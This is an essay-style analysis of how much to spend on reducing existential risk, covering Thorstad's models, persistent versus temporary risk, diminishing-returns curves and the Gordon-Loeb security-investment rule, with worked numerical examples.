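The pattern disappears if people also discount the future simply because it is later. At an extra discount rate of 3% a year, the first halving of the risk adds the equivalent of one year and the second adds only half a year. A risk that no spending can reduce has a similar effect. If half of the original 0.2% annual risk is beyond anyone's control, halving the rest extends the expected future from 500 years to 667, halving it again extends it to 800, and eliminating it would extend it only to 1,000.

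### Reasons to put a lower value on survival

The argument from repeated halvings also assumes that each cut in risk is permanent. Thorstad (2022) calculates the value of a temporary cut in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In that model, every century has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries, is worth f × v.

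Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. The first removes ten times as much risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long. Even eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth just one more century. Cutting the risk in every century for ever is worth more:

value of a permanent cut = f ÷ (1 − f) × v ÷ r

Permanently halving existential risk is worth v ÷ r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century before the halving. Each further halving is therefore worth twice as much as the last. But when the risk starts at 20%, cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, in all future centuries is worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

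In this model V is v ÷ r, which is the value of five centuries at a 20% risk and of 1,000 centuries at 0.1%. A century with ten billion people contains a trillion life-years, worth $100 trillion at $100 each. A basis point of risk reduction is worth $50 billion at the higher risk and $10 trillion at the lower one. If the danger is permanent, people who think humanity is in great danger should pay less for a basis point than people who think it is fairly safe.

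Growth in the value of each century can make V enormous, but mainly when the risk is already low. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad lets each century be worth more than the last. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century is worth a hundred times the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% per century and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the same cut is worth about 60 centuries at 20% risk and 75 million at 0.2%.

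Thorstad also applies the point to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme. They calculated its cost per life-year by assuming that the world would otherwise be safe. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% every century, their lowest estimate rises from 12.5 cents to $50, or to $250 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century. Under the same two assumptions, the higher of their two estimates based on dangerous research rises from $31 to $12,500 and about $62,500. The best health charities would be a better use of the money in most of these cases.

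Persistent risk cuts the population estimates just as sharply. If the risk stays at 20% per century, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives fall to an expected four billion, fewer than the number of people alive today. Humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving the full billion years his estimate assumes.

Humanity could also survive but shrink. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and in many countries they have well below two. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and find that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. Valued at $5,000 each, those people add $100 trillion to $150 trillion to V.

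Thorstad doubts that religious groups with large families will reverse the decline, because their birth rates are falling too and their children don't reliably share their views. He also doubts that technology will, because washing machines and shorter working hours made raising children easier, yet people still had fewer children. But this shows at most that a small future population is likely. Even a 1% chance that Earth sustains a population of ten billion for a million years adds a trillion lives to the expected total, over thirty times the highest projection. Digital minds, if they ever exist, needn't follow human birth rates.

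Alexandrie and Eden accept that the future may be vast, but argue that disasters short of extinction can also put it at stake. In a Malthusian model, scarce natural resources limit the population, so the survivors of a disaster have more resources each and have more children until the population recovers. If social norms determine family size instead, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large indefinitely.

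In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, a disaster has two opposing effects on births. Survivors are richer and can afford more children, but scarce labour raises wages, so they give up more income when they spend time on children. With ordinary values for the inputs, Alexandrie and Eden find that the second effect outweighs the first once a disaster kills more than about 13% of people. The population then ends up even further below its old path than the deaths alone would put it. The Malthusian model does predict recovery, but it fits modern countries badly, since people there have had fewer children as they grew richer. It could apply again if groups with high birth rates spread, or if machines multiplied until energy or land ran short.

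If population losses can last, gains can too. Alexandrie and Eden imagine saving a life for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital, the average amount per person, so that wages and family sizes stay the same. On their assumptions, this makes the population permanently larger by one part in eight billion. Making it 0.01% larger would mean saving 800,000 lives this way, at a cost of $36 billion. That would be worth as much as removing a basis point of extinction risk, however many people live in the future. Reducing extinction risk for $1 billion per basis point would be far cheaper, but the biosecurity programme, at $125 billion or more per basis point, would be more expensive. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the calculation literally, because it requires the economics of family size to stay the same indefinitely.

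One can also object to adding up lives in this way at all. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead defends the case for reducing existential risk but says it is highly sensitive to a few ethical questions. One is whether further periods of human flourishing add less and less value. Beckstead thinks they don't. Someone who thinks they do may hold that the value of the future has an upper limit, say 1,000 times the value of the present century. A one in 10,000 chance of settling the Milky Way could then add no more than a tenth of the present century's value, however many lives were involved. Such a limit stops remote possibilities from determining V, but it makes the value of a happy century depend on how many others there have been, which seems irrelevant to the people living in it.

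### Whether the danger will pass

Defenders of a very large V usually reply that today's high risk is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. On this view, if humanity gets through, the risk falls and stays low.

*High risk, low reward* calculates the value of reducing existential risk when that risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Humanity must then survive the remaining dangerous centuries to reach the safe period, which holds nearly all the value. The table shows the value of that cut as a multiple of the value of a century like the present one.

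| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, a basis point is worth about $8 trillion at $100 per life-year, compared with $50 billion if the risk stays at 20%. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, it hardly matters how safe humanity would be afterwards. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Nearly any precaution is worthwhile if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

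Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting the danger to be short and the risk to fall greatly. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as one rather than as rival nations. But several countries already contain at least a twentieth of the world's people, so a world government would have at most about twenty times as much reason as they do to care about the risk. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of his total. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too. Thorstad takes more seriously the argument that as economies grow, richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less need of extra consumption. He doubts it because it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas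 the largest risks come from new technology, and such technology may make safety work itself dangerous.

He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, the scenario that many people worried about AI find most plausible. Nuclear weapons threaten humanity for as long as they exist, but a very powerful AI might be dangerous only when it is first built. If that went well, the AI could help control other threats.

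The defenders also don't need to show that the danger will probably pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger were certain to last. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites Thorstad's arguments but finds a 2023 reply by the philosopher Richard Chappell persuasive.

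A sceptic can answer that the chance of such a large and rapid fall in risk is closer to one in a thousand, which reduces the value from 16 centuries to about a quarter of a century. But if the later risk might be as low as one in a million per century, a one in a thousand chance of reaching that level would bring the value back to 16 centuries.

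## How a cost-effectiveness figure becomes an enormous budget

A dollar can do 10,000 times more good on existential risk than elsewhere because reducing the risk is cheap or because survival is very valuable. Turning that ratio into a total budget requires applying either the price or the value to the rest of the risk. Removing the rest of the risk at a low price would take a modest sum, while a budget based on the high value of survival would be more than anyone could pay.

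### Extending the price

Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk is about 1,667 basis points. Suppose removing each basis point costs between $100 million and $1 billion. Zhang proposed this range as a funding bar, and others have treated it as a price. Removing all of the risk would then cost $167 billion to $1.67 trillion, under 2% of one year's world product. Even if the protection lasted only ten years and humanity had to keep renewing it, the higher figure would come to $167 billion a year, or 0.17% of world product.

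The table applies the same multiplication to other figures that donors have used.

| Figure | Price per basis point | Cost of removing 1,667 basis points | Share of one year's world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for the AI safety field | $26.7 million | $45 billion | 0.04% |
| Zhang's bar, low end | $100 million | $167 billion | 0.17% |
| Zhang's bar, high end | $1 billion | $1.67 trillion | 1.7% |
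| Cotra's figure for pathogen research | $20 billion | $33 trillion | 33% |

The totals at the top are small because there is only so much risk to remove, and the less each basis point costs, the less it costs to remove all of it. If every basis point costs the same, the total reaches half of world product only if that cost is about $30 billion. At that price, saving the life of someone now alive costs $37,500 in expectation, about eight times what it costs with bednets.

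This is a difficulty for the argument for an enormous budget, which assumes that each dollar will do about as much good as the next one spent, even after trillions have been spent. If removing a basis point of risk costs $100 million, that rate can't hold beyond $167 billion, because by then there would be no risk left to remove.

Later dollars could still go to something else that improves the far future. Greaves and Tarsney define "expansive longtermism" as the view that there are many ways to do this, and that they would remain the best use of money even if they already received more than half of world GDP. They think the most promising candidates outside risk reduction are patient philanthropy (investing money now to give away much later) and space settlement. But they find the case for the expansive view much more speculative than the case for reducing risk, and a ratio calculated for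 existential risk is not evidence of how much a dollar achieves in space settlement.

### Extending the value

NunoSempere estimated that, with almost no discounting of the future, reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth $100 trillion to a world planner, a year's world product. If that value is treated as a budget, humanity should give up a year's output to lower its risk from 16.67% to 16.66%. At that rate, removing the whole risk would take 1,667 years of output.

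The mistake is to budget the most a planner would pay for something instead of its actual price. If NunoSempere budgeted this way, he would set aside at least $6,000 for headphones that cost under $500, and everything he had for running water. Similarly, a planner who values a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk at $100 trillion and can buy it for $1 billion should spend $1 billion.

In a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, estimated both what it would be worth paying to lower existential risk by one percentage point and what it might cost. He calculated that a government cost-benefit test would justify paying up to $16.5 trillion. A donor who cares only about people now alive should pay up to $234 billion, he estimated, because above that the best global health charities save lives more cheaply.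 But he thought it might be possible to buy the reduction for $10 billion. Treating the $16.5 trillion as a budget would therefore mean setting aside a sixth of the world's annual output for something that might cost 1,650 times less.

Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid a 1% risk of death spread over two decades could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". If 0.5% of GDP a year were enough to remove the whole risk, the other 4.5% would be wasted, and if no amount of money could reduce the risk, all 5% would be.

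The ratio of benefit to cost doesn't determine the budget either. A ratio of 1,000 to one could mean that removing a basis point of risk is worth $1 trillion and costs $1 billion, or that it is worth $100 trillion and costs $100 billion. Removing all 1,667 basis points would cost $1.67 trillion in the first case and $167 trillion, more than a year and a half of world output, in the second.

The value of reducing risk sets the highest price worth paying for it. If removing a basis point of risk is worth $100 trillion, a planner who starts buying at $1 billion per basis point should keep buying until the price has risen 100,000-fold. A high valuation therefore leads to a large budget only if the price rises a long way and there is still risk that money can remove.

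### The hundredth billion

An estimate made at today's level of spending gives almost no information about how fast the cost of reducing risk will rise. Todd guessed that the first percentage point of risk reduction would cost $10 billion and the next might cost $100 billion or more. Counting only people now alive, the cost per life saved would then rise from $125 to at least $1,250. He expected the world to spend tens or perhaps hundreds of billions on existential risk over the coming decades whatever any one donor did, so an additional donation would probably do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion.

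Someone can start from a similar price and expect a much slower rise. One participant in Zhang's forum discussion imagined that the effective altruism movement had $50 billion, and guessed that existential risk would be 10% with all of the money, 10.13% without the last $2 billion, and 17% with none of it. On the participant's guesses, reducing risk costs $60 million per basis point for the first $30 billion and about $154 million per basis point for the last $2 billion. The price rises by a factor of about two and a half over $50 billion, whereas Todd's rises at least tenfold between the first percentage point and the second. Neither of them measured anything, and knowing the price of the next basis point wouldn't be enough to tell which of them was right.

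### From a large budget back to a small donation

People also reason in the other direction, from the merits of a vast programme to the merits of a small gift. They argue that if spending 10% of the world's resources on extinction risk would be a great investment, and returns diminish, then one person's tiny contribution must be a great investment too. One commenter questioned this common shortcut in the discussion of *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (MichaelDickens, 2016), which presented a spreadsheet for comparing charities.

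The commenter doubted that returns diminish here, because each halving of the risk adds more years to the expected future than the last. A forum summary of *High risk, low reward* points out that a world in great danger then has to do much more work for the same gain. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and permanently reducing it always costs $1 billion per basis point. The first $1 trillion cuts the risk to 10% and lengthens the expected future from five centuries to ten. The next $900 billion cuts it to 1% and adds ninety centuries. The whole programme may be an excellent investment, but an early donation achieves little unless other people fund the rest.

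The commenter called returns that increase so strongly "extremely unusual" and was open to other models. Such returns also depend on later cuts not costing far more than earlier ones.

The shortcut can fail even when returns do diminish, because a donor adds to what others are already spending. Suppose Todd's first two percentage points cost $110 billion together and a third costs $1 trillion. Together, the three would save the lives of people now alive for an average of about $4,600 each, close to the cost of saving a life with bednets. But if others have already paid for the first two, a donor who helps to buy the third is paying $12,500 per life. Bednets would then do more good with that donor's money, unless counting the lives of future people changes the comparison.

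### Two attempts to bound the price

NunoSempere tried to estimate the lowest and highest amounts a funder should be willing to pay per basis point of risk reduction, without pricing any particular project. For the lower bound, he assumes that people trying to reduce existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion in total, and that the total risk over roughly the next hundred years is 7% to 30%. He argues that spending all of that money would be a good outcome if it reduced the risk to zero. His average is about $5.4 million per basis point, the same as $9 billion divided by 1,667 basis points.

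This bound holds up fairly well. If funders buy the cheapest projects first and run out of money before the risk is gone, they must have paid more than $5.4 million per basis point on average. Their last project must have cost at least as much as the average, so an offer at $5.4 million per basis point would have been better. If the money doesn't run out, they can afford the offer. But the bound depends on how rich the funders are, so ten times as much money would raise it to $54 million even if no project became more expensive.

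For the upper bound, NunoSempere imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, each paid $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. With inputs near the middle of those ranges, about 32 million people earn $63,000 a year for 16 years. That costs roughly $32 trillion in total, or about 2% of today's world product each year. Dividing the total by the 10,000 basis points of risk removed gives his median of about $3.2 billion per basis point.

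NunoSempere's limit measures how large an effort humanity could organise, although he calls it a maximum willingness to pay. A planner who values a basis point of risk reduction at $100 trillion would still buy one for $10 billion if nothing cheaper were left. NunoSempere's asteroid example works out at $100 billion per basis point. He sets a lower limit for AI, pandemics and nuclear war because he expects humanity to cooperate less well against them, but weaker cooperation doesn't make survival less valuable.

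The figure also assumes that existential catastrophe is certain without the project. If the same project instead eliminated Ord's one-in-six risk, it would cost about $19 billion per basis point. The $3 billion is an average over the whole project, so the last basis points could cost far more and still be worth buying.

NunoSempere accepts that the limit doesn't strictly apply to smaller donors, who might cooperate better or care more about the future. He still thinks they should refuse to fund anything more expensive, because a method that costs so much couldn't eliminate the risk even if all of humanity worked on it. This is sensible advice for a donor who can fund AI safety research at about $27 million per basis point, but it is less convincing once the cheaper work is fully funded. Cotra's pathogen research, at $20 billion per basis point, exceeds the limit, yet someone who gives weight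 to future generations could reasonably prefer it to anything in global health.

### What remains after the cheap part

Suppose that 667 of the 1,667 basis points of risk cost $1 billion each to remove. If no amount of money can remove the other 1,000, even a planner who values removing a basis point at $100 trillion spends only $667 billion. But if the other 1,000 cost $50 billion each, the same planner spends another $50 trillion, half of annual world product. A planner who counts only people now alive, and values each life at $5,000, values removing a basis point at $4 billion and so spends $667 billion in both cases.

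Shulman and Thornley give examples of measures a government might turn to after the cheap ones. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, including those that pose only very small risks. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. The United States could pay other countries to let it monitor their water for new pathogens. To fund all this, governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts.

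Shulman and Thornley nevertheless expect such measures to achieve little extra. They argue that a government that funded only what passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Even if they are right, the second government's budget could be enormous. If the colonies and other measures removed ten more basis points of risk for $10 trillion, each basis point would cost $1 trillion, a hundredth of what the planner thinks it is worth.

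Much more risk might remain. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable systems and making them safer. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a figure that is assumed rather than estimated. Moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers it to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the dangerous period. Gan also tested rules that slow the work on capabilities as well. For the same loss to customers, none of them lowers the risk by more than one further percentage point. That leaves about 5,000 basis points of risk, and the case for a much larger budget depends on how many of them more spending could remove and how quickly the price would rise.

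## How the shape of diminishing returns sets the best budget

A planner who knows the whole returns curve can work out the best budget from it. Let R(x) be the existential risk that remains after x dollars of spending, and V the value of survival. Spending x dollars lowers the risk from R(0) to R(x), so the net gain is:

net gain = V × (R(0) − R(x)) − x

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the first part of that expression. If returns diminish, it eventually adds exactly a dollar, and the planner should stop there. The optimal budget, x*, therefore satisfies:

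risk removed by the last dollar × V = $1

In calculus notation, this is −R′(x*) × V = 1, where R′ is the slope of R, the change in risk per extra dollar. Spending reduces risk, so R′ is negative and the minus sign makes the left side positive.

The rule is easier to apply as a maximum price per basis point, which is V ÷ 10,000. The planner should buy the cheapest basis points first and stop when the next one costs more than that. If V is $40 trillion, which values eight billion people at $5,000 each, the maximum is $4 billion per basis point. If V is $8,000 trillion, or $1 million per person, the maximum is $800 billion. If even the first basis point costs more than the maximum, the best budget is zero.

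This version of the rule assumes that every dollar the planner takes from the rest of the economy has the same value. That is reasonable for a budget of 1% of world product but unrealistic for one of 50%, because losing a dollar of consumption hurts people more as they get poorer. The assumption makes it easier to see the effect of the returns curve by itself.

### Three curves with the same starting price

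Suppose existential risk is 10%, or 1,000 basis points, and removing the first basis point costs $1 billion. Here are three curves that fit both facts:

- Exponential: remaining risk = 10% × e^(−x/$1 trillion)
- Power law: remaining risk = 10% ÷ (1 + x/$1 trillion)
- Logarithmic: risk removed = 0.001 × ln(1 + x/$10 billion)

On the exponential curve, every $693 billion halves the remaining risk. On the power-law curve, the first halving costs $1 trillion, the next $2 trillion and the one after that $4 trillion. On the logarithmic curve, once spending is well above $10 billion, each doubling of the total removes about seven more basis points of risk, so going from $10 trillion to $20 trillion removes no more than going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. The reduction on this curve would eventually exceed the total risk, but only after spending passed 10^53 dollars.

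Applying the rule to each curve gives a formula for the optimal budget:

- Exponential: x* = $1 trillion × ln(0.1V/$1 trillion)
- Power law: x* = $1 trillion × (√(0.1V/$1 trillion) − 1)
- Logarithmic: x* = 0.001V − $10 billion

When V is $40 trillion, 0.1V/$1 trillion is 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the exponential budget is about $1.39 trillion. The square root of 4 is 2, so the power-law budget is $1 trillion. The logarithmic budget is $40 billion minus $10 billion, or $30 billion.

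The table adds two higher values of V. The highest is a million times $8,000 trillion, which is close to the value of 10^18 future lives (Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate) at $5,000 a life. The brackets show how long the world economy takes to produce each sum.

| Value of survival | Exponential | Power law | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 trillion | $1.4 trillion (5 days) | $1 trillion (4 days) | $30 billion (under 3 hours) |
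| $8,000 trillion | $6.7 trillion (24 days) | $27 trillion (100 days) | $8 trillion (29 days) |
| $8 billion trillion | $20.5 trillion (75 days) | $28,000 trillion (283 years) | $8 million trillion (80,000 years) |

These are one-off totals. Spread over ten years, the largest exponential budget would take about 2% of world product a year.

Returns diminish in all nine cases, yet two of the budgets are 283 and 80,000 times annual world product. From the second row to the third, V grows by a factor of a million. The logarithmic budget grows by the same factor, the power-law budget by a factor of about a thousand, and the exponential budget by a factor of only about three. Someone who accepts the exponential curve can therefore place an astronomical value on survival without recommending a similarly large budget. On that curve, even Bostrom's 10^52 future lives, valued at $5,000 each, would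 justify spending only $98 trillion, just under one year's world product.

Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out a large budget, and in some cases they make the best budget larger. If every basis point of risk cost $1 billion to remove, the planner would remove all 1,000 for $1 trillion and then stop. At the highest value of V, all three curves lead to bigger budgets than that, because each dollar removes less risk and the planner still has risk left that is worth removing after spending $1 trillion. Diminishing returns shrink the budget when V is low enough that further reductions soon cost more than they are worth. At a V of $40 trillion, for example, the logarithmic curve cuts the best budget from $1 trillion to $30 billion.

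### How steep is steep enough

Multiplying V by ten also multiplies the acceptable price per basis point by ten. How much the best budget then grows depends on the curve. On the exponential curve, it grows by $2.3 trillion, however large it already was. On the power-law curve, it grows to roughly 3.2 times its previous size, and on the logarithmic curve to roughly ten times. Raising V from $8,000 trillion to a million times as much takes six tenfold increases, so on the exponential curve the best budget grows by 6 × $2.3 trillion, from $6.7 trillion to $20.5 trillion.

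More generally, suppose that, once spending is large, the risk removed by each further dollar is proportional to total spending raised to the power −η. The best budget then grows in proportion to V raised to the power 1/η. The value of η is 1 for the logarithmic curve and 2 for the power-law curve. On the exponential curve, the risk removed by each further dollar eventually falls faster than any fixed η allows.

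The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* connects η to the supply of good projects. If project quality follows a Pareto distribution, with excellent projects rare and mediocre ones common, and funders choose the best projects first, returns diminish at a constant η. The more money the mediocre projects can absorb, the lower η is.

Returns can also diminish more slowly than on the logarithmic curve. The post reports that Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's grants in 2021. With that η, doubling the value of the benefits would multiply the best budget by more than six, as long as there was still risk left to remove. But if the curve otherwise began like the logarithmic one, about $7.7 trillion would remove all 1,000 basis points of existential risk, leaving nothing more to buy. The largest budgets come from curves on which the price of removing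 more risk rises slowly enough to stay acceptable but fast enough that some risk always remains.

Diminishing returns keep the best budget below a given limit only if the price of the next basis point of risk reduction exceeds V ÷ 10,000 before spending reaches that limit. The table shows how that price rises.

| Already spent | Exponential | Power law | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
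| $10 billion | $1.01 billion | $1.02 billion | $2 billion |
| $100 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $11 billion |
| $1 trillion | $2.7 billion | $4 billion | $101 billion |
| $10 trillion | $22 trillion | $121 billion | $1 trillion |
| $100 trillion | over $10^52 | $10.2 trillion | $10 trillion |

A planner with a V of $8,000 trillion will pay up to $800 billion per basis point. If the limit is $10 trillion, a tenth of a year's world product, the budget stays under it on the exponential and logarithmic curves, because the next basis point costs more than $800 billion before spending reaches the limit. On the power-law curve, the next basis point still costs only $121 billion at that limit, so the planner keeps spending until the budget reaches $27 trillion.

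If V is a million times higher, removing a basis point of risk is worth $800,000 trillion. After spending equal to a full year's world product, removing the next basis point would still cost only about $10 trillion on the power-law and logarithmic curves, around 80,000 times less than it is worth. Returns on both curves diminish far too slowly to keep the best budget below a year's world product. The budget is sure to have a limit for every possible V only if there is a point beyond which money cannot remove any more risk. The model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* allows for some risk that money cannot remove by combining an exponential curve with a floor.

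### What would produce each curve

An exponential curve would make sense if humanity protected itself with independent layers of defence. If each layer costs the same and stops half of the dangers that reach it, each payment halves the remaining risk. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, models computer security in a similar way. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every protection, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting past each one. If the buyer starts with the protections that give the best value, later ones remove a smaller share of the remaining risk per dollar, as on the power-law curve.

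A logarithmic curve could arise if reducing risk means solving many unrelated problems. Cotton-Barratt considers a field in which the difficulty of problems varies enormously and has little to do with how useful the solutions are. Such a field might have as many problems that cost $100 million to $1 billion to solve as problems that cost $10 million to $100 million. Solving the more expensive group costs about ten times as much and does the same good. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore brings roughly the same benefit.

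Cotton-Barratt expects this pattern to hold only over the middle range of a field and to break down near its beginning and end. The largest figure in the budget table, 80,000 years of world product, depends on new problems worth solving continuing to appear in the same pattern long after the world has spent more than any field has ever received. The logarithmic curve may be useless for estimating a budget that large, even if it is a fair guide to the first trillion dollars.

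The two mechanisms can also combine. Several threats might each respond exponentially to spending but at very different rates. Spending would quickly remove most of the risk from the threats that respond fastest and then move to the slower ones, so total risk would fall more slowly than any single exponential curve with the same initial cost per unit of risk reduction.

### Why today's price can't settle the question

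All three curves start at $1 billion per basis point, so knowing today's price or ratio of benefit to cost exactly would not show which curve is right. If a dollar spent on risk reduction today does 10,000 times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere, the planner should keep spending until the price is 10,000 times today's. That takes about $9 trillion on the exponential curve and about $100 trillion on each of the other two.

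Watching the price rise as spending grows would give some information but could easily mislead. After the first $10 billion, the price has doubled on the logarithmic curve and hardly changed on the others. A planner might conclude that logarithmic returns diminish fastest and call for the smallest budget. That would be right if V were $40 trillion but badly wrong if it were a million times $8,000 trillion. At high values of V, the best budget depends on the price after many trillions of dollars of spending, and the first few billion reveal little about that. Estimates of the price are also often wrong by a factor of three or ten, so a doubling would be hard to detect.

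A small chance that returns diminish slowly can determine the best budget, even if a planner strongly believes they diminish fast. Suppose the planner thinks the exponential curve is 90% likely and the logarithmic curve 10% likely, and has to commit to a budget in advance. If V is $8,000 trillion, the best budget is about $6.7 trillion, almost the same as for the exponential curve alone. If V is a million times as large, the exponential curve alone would justify only about $20 trillion, but the 10% chance of the logarithmic curve justifies $800,000 trillion, or 8,000 years of world product. A small chance of a vast future can determine V in a similar way.

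A real planner wouldn't have to commit in advance. On the logarithmic curve, spending $1 trillion lowers the risk by about 46 basis points. A planner who spent that much and found that the risk had fallen by more than 600 would know that this curve was wrong. But nobody can measure existential risk directly, so the planner might spend a great deal before learning which curve was right.

### The 37% rule from information security

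Economists who study computer security have worked on almost the same problem: how much a firm should spend to protect its data from a breach when returns diminish. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) found that for two broad families of returns curves, the best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. If a firm has a 20% chance of losing $10 million, its expected loss is $2 million, and it should spend at most about $740,000 on protection. A similar rule for existential risk would limit the budget even if no one knew the exact curve.

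In the model, L is the potential loss, already adjusted for the chance that nobody attacks, and v is the chance of a breach if the firm buys no extra protection. The expected loss without extra protection is therefore vL. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of a breach from v to S(z, v). The firm should spend until another dollar lowers the expected loss by one dollar, which is the planner's rule with L in place of V.

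Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that the curve is smooth. With enough money the firm can make the chance as small as it likes, but never zero. They also assume that the firm faces one threat in a single period, pays no fixed cost before its spending starts to work, and is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. The two families are:

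- S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β, where β is at least 1
- S = v^(αz + 1)

In both families, α measures how productive the spending is. The power-law curve in the three-curve example belongs to the first family, with β equal to 1. The exponential curve belongs to the second, because each equal increase in the exponent on v shrinks S by the same proportion.

For the first family, the best budget is at most (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss. This limit is 25% when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows. With a 10% risk and a V of $40 trillion, the expected loss is $4 trillion. The power-law budget of $1 trillion is exactly 25% of that, the largest share possible for this curve. The exponential budget is about 35% of the expected loss.

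Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to every curve that met their assumptions. Lelarge later proved it for any log-convex curve, meaning one on which each further dollar removes at most as large a proportion of the remaining risk as the dollar before. Baryshnikov independently proved the same result, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

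The proof is short. Let A be the expected loss before any spending and B the expected loss that remains at the best budget, x*. At that point, an extra dollar lowers the loss by a dollar, which is a proportion 1/B of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, so A must be at least B × e^(x*/B). It follows that:

x*/A ≤ (x*/B) × e^(−x*/B) ≤ 1/e

The middle expression reaches its maximum of 1/e when the firm spends exactly as much as the loss it still expects.

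### Where the rule fails

The rule does not hold for every curve with diminishing returns. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* considers a threat that spending a fixed sum, b, would eliminate. The chance of a breach is v × (1 − z/b)^k until spending, z, reaches b, and zero after that. Each dollar still removes less risk than the one before, but it removes a growing proportion of the remaining risk. If k is 3, the best budget can reach 44% of the expected loss, and this maximum approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. Willemson then shows how to adjust the curve so that it never quite reaches zero and meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions.

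One of those conditions is that the rate at which returns diminish does not change suddenly. Willemson sees no good reason to assume this, and without it k can be close to 1, meaning that the price hardly rises until the threat is gone. The best budget can then approach 100% of the expected loss. For example, if each of 1,000 basis points of risk costs a constant $1 billion to remove and is worth $1.01 billion, a planner should spend $1 trillion to avoid an expected loss of $1.01 trillion.

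*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model for businesses, acknowledges that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions don't hold.

Projects that work only when complete cause a different problem. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the share of the expected loss that a firm may have to spend, and that if the cost is high enough, the firm should spend nothing. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the model to a planned Japanese scheme that will rate firms' security at three, four or five stars. A firm that spends slightly too little for the next star gets no better rating, so it has to compare a few possible budgets instead of asking what the next dollar would do.

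Much spending on existential risk could be all-or-nothing. Suppose a network of shelters costs $500 billion and removes 100 basis points of risk, but half a network removes none. A planner who looked only at the next dollar would never start building, so the planner should compare the whole cost with the whole benefit. If V is $40 trillion, the network is worth $400 billion and the planner should reject it. If V is $8,000 trillion, it is worth $80 trillion and the planner should build it. When the available projects are this large, the best budget stays the same as V rises, then jumps once another project is worth more than it costs.

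Gordon and Loeb also found that a higher risk doesn't always justify more spending. In their second family of curves, very vulnerable data is so expensive to protect that the firm does best to leave it unprotected. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, protection is worth buying only if the chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. Similarly, a planner who learned that a threat was much more likely than expected might have reason to spend less on it, if the same news meant that money could do little to stop it.

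### Why 37% is no limit on existential risk spending

All three curves in the example satisfy the 37% rule at every value of V in the table. The logarithmic curve's budget of 80,000 years of world product is only 1% of the expected loss. The rule limits spending to a fraction of the expected loss, and when that loss is large enough, even a small fraction of it exceeds the world's resources.

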